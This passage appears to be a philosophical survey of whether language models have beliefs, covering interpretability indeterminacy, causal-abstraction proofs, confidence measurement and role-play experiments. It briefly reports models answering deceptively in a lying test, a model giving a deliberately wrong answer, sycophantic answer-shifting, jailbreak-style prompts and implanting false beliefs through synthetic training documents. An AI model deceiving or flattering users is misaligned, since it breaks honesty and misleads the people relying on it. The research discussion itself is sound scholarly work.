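Other methods go beyond single directions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research from 2025 that traced, step by step, how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku turned an input into an output. The model combined separately stored facts to answer questions, and used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. In 2026, researchers reported training language models to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These methods show much more about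 what a model is doing, but someone still has to decide which description of its activations is right.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm that a network uses and where in the network each step happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

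One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either check succeeds.

A single neuron can match more than one step in a computation. Suppose its activation is the sum of its two inputs, so that it is 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron computes "or". If we count only activations above 1.5, it computes "and".

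Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways, first by searching for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when the researchers changed the activations. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to place them in it.

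As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one, and preferring the simplest interpretation did not single one out either.

These counts come from tiny networks and don't prove a general result. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

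The explanations also disagree less than the numbers suggest. The neuron that adds its inputs carries the information for both "or" and "and", so both descriptions of it can be true. A circuit that works after everything else is removed may play little part when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would account for the parts an explanation leaves out. For belief, the serious cases are those in which two explanations assign incompatible contents to the same activations and both pass the stricter tests.

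### A proof that any algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about one of these tests, causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Researchers usually test whether a network implements a particular algorithm by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the algorithm first checks whether two shapes match and then uses the result. Researchers run the network on a matching pair and a non-matching pair, then take the activations that supposedly store the result in one run and copy them into the other. If the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give with the copied result, this is evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

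The result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map. This is a one-to-one function that turns the activations at a layer into a new set of numbers, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own place. They swap the new numbers and then convert everything back to activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task will fit any network under five assumptions:

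- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain how this can happen. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can assign each input the values that the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, the map can convert the new numbers into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The map then works much like Block's lookup table, and the network supplies little more than a label for each input.

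Sutter and colleagues then found such maps in practice, using Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to ..." with the right name, which only the larger models learned to do. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm passed the swapping test every time even on models with random, untrained parameters, which could not do the task at all.

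They didn't succeed with every algorithm. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, an algorithm that copied the first input passed only about half the tests. They suspected their maps were too simple.

### From reshuffled names to alignment maps

The proof resembles the permutation argument, which reshuffled what names refer to and adjusted the predicates so that every sentence kept its truth value. An alignment map also changes what each part stands for while preserving the overall results. But the permutation kept the pattern of relations among the objects, whereas alignment maps can make two algorithms with quite different steps fit the same network, so the proof is closer to Putnam's argument that a consistent theory can be made true of almost anything. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the proof as a stronger version of older arguments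 that even ordinary objects implement any computation.

The proof is also weaker than the permutation argument in one way. The reshuffled names fitted every possible situation, but the proof covers only changes to activations that copy values the network could reach from real inputs or from other changes of this kind. Setting activations to values that never normally occur might still distinguish two algorithms.

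The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. In their largest language model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only with training, roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the maps reflected something the model had learned. Like Lewis's preference for natural properties, the restriction excludes strange interpretations that fit the data.

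But restricting the maps to linear ones needs a justification, because there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and linear maps would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because more complicated maps can capture that information but also allow spurious fits. One could prefer the simplest map that works, but they see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map.

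Linear maps can go wrong too. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers a network with an extra neuron that has no effect on its output. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that the network does use, for instance to mark a noun as singular or plural. Suppose that −1 on this direction means singular and a positive number means plural, and that the map treats the sum of the two values as one feature:

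| | Direction for number | Idle neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Second sentence | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| First sentence after the swap | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both nouns are singular. To make the first sentence's sum equal the second's, the map has to add 6, which it does by adding 3 to each of the two values. The network now treats the noun as plural, so the information in the idle neuron seems to affect the output, although the network never uses it.

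Even when researchers have the right algorithm, they may not know where in the network its steps take place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond alike to every matching change, this may not show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that more than one alignment map can connect the same two models.

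If any map is allowed, someone might also fit either theory of space to the foreign physicist's brain states. It would then be indeterminate which theory he believes, unless representation itself requires a reasonably simple map. It is plausible that this requirement excludes the wildest maps, which supply nearly all the content themselves, but much less plausible that it sets an exact line between linear and slightly curved ones.

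### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein still expect internal evidence to be decisive for representationalists. They argue that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but that researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models. They think there is already strong evidence that language models represent the world. They are less sure whether the models also have beliefs and desires, because a model's answers can change a great deal when someone rewords a question.

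Such instability has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no settled view, or it may have one but say whatever seems likely to please the user. Both explanations could fit the same answers, but looking inside the model might help to choose between them. If a state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions stays the same while the answers vary, that supports the second explanation.

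Internal evidence could also help with the medical system, whose past decisions fit two causal models. If researchers could identify the model it uses, they could predict how it would treat patients on the second drug before running a trial. The trial would then show whether they had identified the right model.

Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods can identify beliefs without much more attention to behaviour. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. An engineer may accept that a bridge will carry the heaviest possible load, and design it accordingly, without believing it ever will. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across practical situations. Both can guide action, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so a state could meet most of the conditions for belief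 and still be acceptance. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what changes.

They also warn that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In the Othello model, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the squares by colour or by whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe.

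Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Some electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that hunting involves much narrower signals. When they applied those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

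This is a good reason to study behaviour before deciding what to look for inside. It doesn't show that behaviour can replace internal evidence, since the scientists still had to find the mechanism, and watching Block's machine for an hour wouldn't reveal that it was looking up its answers. This limitation matters less to Friedman and Duede, because they mainly want to know when people can trust and control language models, and they think studying behaviour can often settle that without settling whether the models have beliefs. They cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues in which models changed both their stated opinions and their choices after reading about or debating a topic, which is useful to know whether or not those opinions were beliefs.

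A single experiment could combine the two approaches. Researchers could make mistakes more serious while keeping the evidence the same, and record both what the model does and the state they take to be its belief. If the model becomes more cautious but the state doesn't change, the state looks more like belief than acceptance. If the state changes with the stakes, it is probably not belief.

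## What happens when researchers infer the beliefs of language models?

Researchers who test language models often report how confident a model is in its answers, and they usually infer this from what it writes. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three common methods, using the example of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They can ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it answers Fincher. Or they can ask "True or false?" and look up the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next word.

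A model chooses its words partly at random, so when it states a percentage it could easily have stated another. Asking many times evens out the luck, but the results then depend on a setting called the temperature, which the user chooses. The model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ₖ = e^(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σ e^(*x*ᵢ/*T*),

where *x*ₖ is the score of word *k*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and "Fincher" scores two points more than "Tarantino". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Fincher" about 88 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 98 per cent of the time, and at 2 only 73 per cent. It would be odd if users could change how strongly a model believes something by adjusting this setting.

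Keeling and Street think a temperature of 1 may avoid the distortion, because training typically uses that value. But they know of no mechanism that would make how often a model gives an answer match its degree of belief. Next-word probabilities raise a different problem, because models assign them to words, whereas beliefs are about propositions. A model might give 70 per cent to "Yes" and 12 per cent to "probably", and it is unclear how to combine these into one degree of belief. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

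### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that affects many answers, each of which measures it imperfectly. If a model behaves as though it had a certain degree of belief, an observer who estimates that degree from some of its answers should be able to predict the rest.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of question:

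- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The model saw details such as age, weight and medical history, taken from a US health survey.
- Is this player a werewolf? In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find out who they are. The model saw what one of the other players could see.
- Did condition A of a social science experiment produce a higher average result than condition B? The model read what the participants in each condition had seen.

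There were 500 cases of each kind, and Smolin and Wilder asked every model for 16 outputs per case. One was a probability written as a number, and two were choices from five categories, such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these came without further instructions, and the other 12 used three framings:

| Framing | Example |
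|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. |
| Bet | Accepting the bet gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. |
| Cost of errors | Failing to screen a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one. |

A model that assigns the disease a probability above 20 per cent should say yes in all three examples. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected gain from the bet is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is more than 1/5. Smolin and Wilder also used 2, 9 and 19 in place of 4, which moves the threshold to 33.3, 10 and 5 per cent.

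They call the hidden degree of belief *z*. Its odds are *z*/(1 − *z*), and logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of those odds. For each yes-or-no decision they assume that

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β × logit(*z*), with β > 0.

The value of *z* varies from case to case, but α and β are fixed for a given decision and determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. Suppose it switches at *z* = 0.2 and β is 2. Its answer is then yes half the time when *z* is 0.2, about 94 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5, and about 16 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1. A larger β would make the switch more abrupt. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the probability the model writes down equals *z* on average.

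They estimated α and β from about two thirds of the cases and tested their predictions on others. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions.

The predictions were good for highly capable models. They had a concordance (the proportion of pairs of cases put in the right order) of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5, and they explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weak models scored much lower on both measures, and scores broadly rose with general capability.

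In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in a framing, a subject area, or both, that they had not used to estimate the link. They did this by building the threshold τ from the instructions into the formula:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)],

with the same α and β for all three framings. For the strongest models, the ranking was still almost perfect and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than before.

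In the best models, asking for one probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance above chance that all the other answers gave together. In weak models it was a much poorer guide. This partly answers Keeling and Street's doubts about stated percentages, but it only compares one kind of output with others and doesn't check any of them against an independent measure of belief.

### Why the link has to be simple

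Smolin and Wilder warn that if they allowed any link between *z* and the answers, a single number could encode arbitrary behaviour. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can come out in 2¹³ = 8,192 ways. Someone could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 intervals and assign a different pattern of decisions to each. Some value of *z* would then match all thirteen decisions of any model, even one that decided by tossing coins. The value would only pick out an interval, and the link would supply the decisions, much as complicated alignment maps fitted algorithms to untrained networks.

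Testing whether *z* predicts answers that weren't used to estimate it gives some protection, because past coin tosses, for example, wouldn't help anyone predict the next one. But a complicated link between *z* and the answers might predict well without describing anything like a belief. For example, a model might screen patients when *z* was between 0.2 and 0.4 and send them home when it was higher. Requiring β to be positive excludes this, because the model must then be more likely to answer yes as *z* rises.

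Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible link that still had to rise with *z*, and a version with two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither predicted noticeably better. They also checked whether the decisions contained information about the true answer, such as whether the patient really had kidney disease, beyond what *z* contained. If so, the model would be using information missing from its supposed belief. For highly capable models, the extra information was below 5 per cent on their relative measure.

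Even so, something very simple could pass the test. A spreadsheet that calculates a risk score for each patient and compares it with the threshold in the instructions would be perfectly predictable from one number. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They studied only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, so their results may not extend to long tasks. They also left out every case in which they couldn't read at least one of the 16 outputs. This removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but none for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the results may make some weaker models look more orderly than they are.

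### Stating one probability and betting on another

Suppose a model says that an event is 60 per cent likely, but turns down a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above one third. We could conclude that the model has no coherent belief about the event, or that it has one but handles bets badly.

To see how common such mismatches are, Smolin and Wilder calculated the value of *z* at which each model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. Of the three models whose results they show, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely. The thresholds of the two weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, depended on the framing. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes in the other framings, but differences between framings largely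 disappeared in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder don't call the differences irrational, since a reluctance to bet could reflect an aversion to risk. They think even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, because their answers vary systematically with *z* in every framing. But these models don't seem to work out a probability and then apply the rule in the instructions to it. The same value of *z* may lead to a yes in one framing and a no in another.

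### Playing a part or believing it

In these experiments the researchers gave the models information and asked for judgements about it. Beliefs are harder to infer when the prompt also describes who the model is supposed to be. Smith and colleagues discuss an example from MASK, a set of tests for lying. In the instructions, the model is a secret agent who guards documents under the White House, and there has been a security incident that nobody else knows about. The president then asks whether the documents are still secure.

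Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention and assured the president that everything was secure. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed there was a president to deceive, because the reply reads like fiction, with descriptions of posture and gaze between the lines of speech. They also asked several models whether instructions like the ones it had received were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models mostly called them unconvincing, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed who would write them, it often named AI safety researchers. When someone told the model it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini.

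Telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing no longer worked when its instructions identified it as Qwen, a rival language model. Smith and colleagues had to question it at length and show it convincing evidence, or use contrived prompts of the kind that get around a model's safeguards. They conclude that the instructions probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume that it believes the same in another. But if the instructions change its belief, a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere.

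Gemini might also just have been obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that it did go back to being Gemini if the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen". That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that only follows instructions would also stop pretending when told to, but would have no pretence to stop if its instructions said that it is Qwen. Gemini also gave up identities that were obviously fictional or otherwise implausible, which is better evidence because it suggests that it matters how believable the instructions are.

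Smith and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the models' unknown goals. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so we can often work out one from the other two. Animals mostly want to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so different combinations of belief and desire may explain the same output, as with Ana's umbrella.

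For example, a user asked the model Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help him build a biological weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma chose a wrong answer. It might have believed the answer was right, or known it was wrong and wanted to mislead him. But in many of its replies it went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt his plans. Smith and colleagues think it may have been trying to refuse while still giving him the single letter he asked for.

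We can compare what people and animals say or signal with what they do. But in an ordinary conversation, a language model only produces words, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell which statement shows what it believes. Models that use software tools or write and run programs give researchers more evidence, because their actions may conflict with what they say.

Researchers have also tried to create a belief through training, so that they know in advance what the model believes. They write many documents about a world in which some false claim is true, and train the model on them. They still have to check whether the training worked. According to Smith and colleagues, *Believe it or not* (Slocum and colleagues, 2025) found that this method sometimes implants a belief and sometimes doesn't, and that it fails more often when the claim is implausible. A model that repeats the claim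 therefore may not believe it. Smith and colleagues also describe work in which researchers trained models to assume that the user was a man or a woman without directly saying so. The assumption still affected the models' answers, which is better evidence of a belief than a statement would be.

### Which of these disputes could anyone settle?

Further tests could probably show whether Gemini believed that it was Qwen. Researchers have mostly asked it about itself, and a model that was only obeying its instructions would give the same answers. They could instead give it a task that depends on its identity without mentioning identity, such as choosing which company's manual to consult about its own limits. If it chose the manual for Qwen, belief would be a better explanation than obedience. They could also gradually give it more evidence that it is Gemini, since a belief should weaken as the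 evidence against it grows. A model that was playing the part very thoroughly might pass all these tests, but if its behaviour never differed from that of a model that believed it was Qwen, an interpretivist would say that it did believe this.

The secret agent case is different. Gemini may have taken the scene to be fiction while writing it, or it may not have considered the question until somebody asked. Asking again won't settle which, because the question may itself prompt the thought, but looking at its activations might. If researchers found a state that marked the scene as fiction before anyone raised the issue, and changing that state changed how Gemini wrote, this would be good evidence that it had taken the scene to be fiction all along. Someone who thinks that beliefs are dispositions could object that being ready to call the scene fiction already counts as believing that it is,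 so there is nothing more to find out.

For the exact degree of belief of a weak model, there may be no answer at all. Suppose that in cases where the model says "60 per cent", it is equally likely to accept or decline a bet that needs only 33.3 per cent to be worthwhile. Two accounts fit:

- It believes the event is 60 per cent likely and is reluctant to bet.
- It believes the event is 33.3 per cent likely, treats the bet as the instructions imply, and overstates probabilities when asked.

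The odds are 1.5 on the first account and 0.5 on the second. If we divide the odds for each of the model's degrees of belief by three, and adjust α and the assumption about what the model writes down, we get the same predictions for everything it says and chooses. Smolin and Wilder's method gives 60 per cent because they assume that *z* matches the stated probability on average. That is a sensible convention, but they could equally have assumed that *z* matches the bets.

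The other framings might favour one account if their results agreed, but in weak models they often don't. An internal state that encoded a definite number might also settle which account is right. If the model only has a state that makes both high percentages and accepted bets more likely, nothing makes 60 right rather than 33.3, and it is indeterminate whether the model considers the event more likely than not. The indeterminacy would still be limited, because the model ranks events by likelihood in the same order on both accounts.

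### Beliefs or quasi-beliefs

Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's "What does ChatGPT want?" (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". If this interpretivist view is right, there is a good case that the strongest models have beliefs about kidney disease and werewolves. But the definition sets no threshold for "sufficiently well", so some models between the strongest and the weakest may be borderline cases, in which nothing settles whether they have beliefs at all.

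In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if an appropriate way of interpreting its behaviour attributes the corresponding belief to it. An interpretivist would say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers offers this only as a definition of his new term. He can then explain what a model does by its quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, while leaving open whether it also has beliefs and desires.

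In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon thinks that language models differ from ELIZA in kind, and that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. ELIZA would do badly in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, since it could hardly make the 13 decisions. But the spreadsheet would do very well, so good predictions in a narrow area don't answer Congdon's objection. It seems more relevant that the strongest models remained predictable when the subject and the framing changed together.

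The new term also doesn't describe what most researchers mean when they say that a model is confident. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean this literally. For example, researchers who want to train honest models worry that a model might state accurate probabilities just by imitating someone well informed. That worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence could differ from the probabilities it states.

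On this reading, researchers are claiming that models, like people, have real mental states that help to cause their behaviour. Keeling and Street find this plausible but unproven. Either degrees of belief or statistical patterns in the language a model learned from might best explain how it navigates a place described in text. Probes that predict whether a statement is true wouldn't satisfy Keeling and Street either, because the probes would also work if the model had stronger desires about true statements than about false ones. Smolin and Wilder's results add to the evidence, but they don't establish what causes the answers.

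### Which entity holds the belief?

So far "the model" has meant a trained network, which can take part in many conversations at once. Each conversation gives the network different text, so a belief might belong to the network itself or only to the network combined with that text. Smolin and Wilder call this combination an instance. A belief could also belong to a persona, a character the network plays, such as the secret agent.

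Smolin and Wilder tested how much the instance matters, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and since they choose words partly at random, they may reason differently about the same case. For each of 30 cases in each subject area, the researchers had each model produce five separate pieces of reasoning. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers for each model in each area.

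Answers about a case were more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case. One piece of reasoning might lead to answers around 30 per cent and another to answers around 50 per cent.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked for all 16 outputs after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece still helped predict answers that followed another, which suggests that instances of a network tend to have similar beliefs. But answers that followed the same piece were usually better predictors, sometimes by a lot. It therefore seems useful to attribute some beliefs to the network and others to the instance. Smolin and Wilder ran these experiments on only two models, neither among the strongest, and don't claim to have resolved the question.

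Chalmers thinks we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. On this view, an entity in one conversation can quasi-believe it is Qwen while another, running on the same network, quasi-believes it is Gemini. Neither contradicts itself, just as two people who have heard different news can disagree without contradicting themselves. A commenter on the blog pauldfr similarly blames much of the talk about role play on a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

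This helps explain why prompts change beliefs so readily, but it doesn't settle every case of role play. A single conversation can include several characters, as when a user asks for a dialogue between a detective and a thief. Something in that conversation presumably takes the scene to be fiction, whatever the detective believes. Also, if a belief belongs only to one conversation, researchers who discover it learn less about how the model will behave in the next.

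### Do the outputs mean anything?

Smolin and Wilder read "0.6" as a probability and "Accept the bet" as a choice. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that such outputs have no literal meaning. They claim that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models lack them.

They support the first claim with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. Most people would still call what she said false, so her intention seems to determine what she said, even though her listeners understood something else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because sounds and marks could follow endlessly many conventions and a speaker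 has to pick out one of them. If a language model produced the same sentence without any such intention, there would be no fact of the matter about which kind of bat the sentence referred to.

Their case for the second claim is less convincing. They point out that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true of the first step, but later layers revise this encoding using the surrounding words, so the model can represent "bat" differently in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. This doesn't show that the model intends anything, but the information needed to tell the two meanings apart isn't necessarily lost. They also argue that a model trained to predict text could at most have beliefs about which pieces of text go together. But in learning to make good predictions, a system may learn about more than the text itself, as the network trained on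 lists of Othello moves did when it learned to represent the board.

Other philosophers reject the first claim, or at least the need for the model to have its own intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano just by picking up his name from people who use it, even if everything she believes about him is false. A language model also gets its words from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

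Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even new sentences from a model might inherit their meaning from the human text it learned from. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the names a model uses have no such link to human speakers, but that its outputs can still be meaningful, and true or false, because of the intentions behind its design. If either view is right, an output can have meaning even if the model believes and intends nothing.

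An interpretivist can also answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye. If attributing beliefs and desires to a system has only to predict its behaviour well for the system to have them, the same should be true of intentions. A model whose answers are best predicted by supposing that it intends to report a probability would then have that intention, and its "0.6" would have a meaning by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard. They could avoid this conclusion by saying that intentions depend on how a system works inside, but they would then need better evidence about language models than the way these systems encode a word at the first step.
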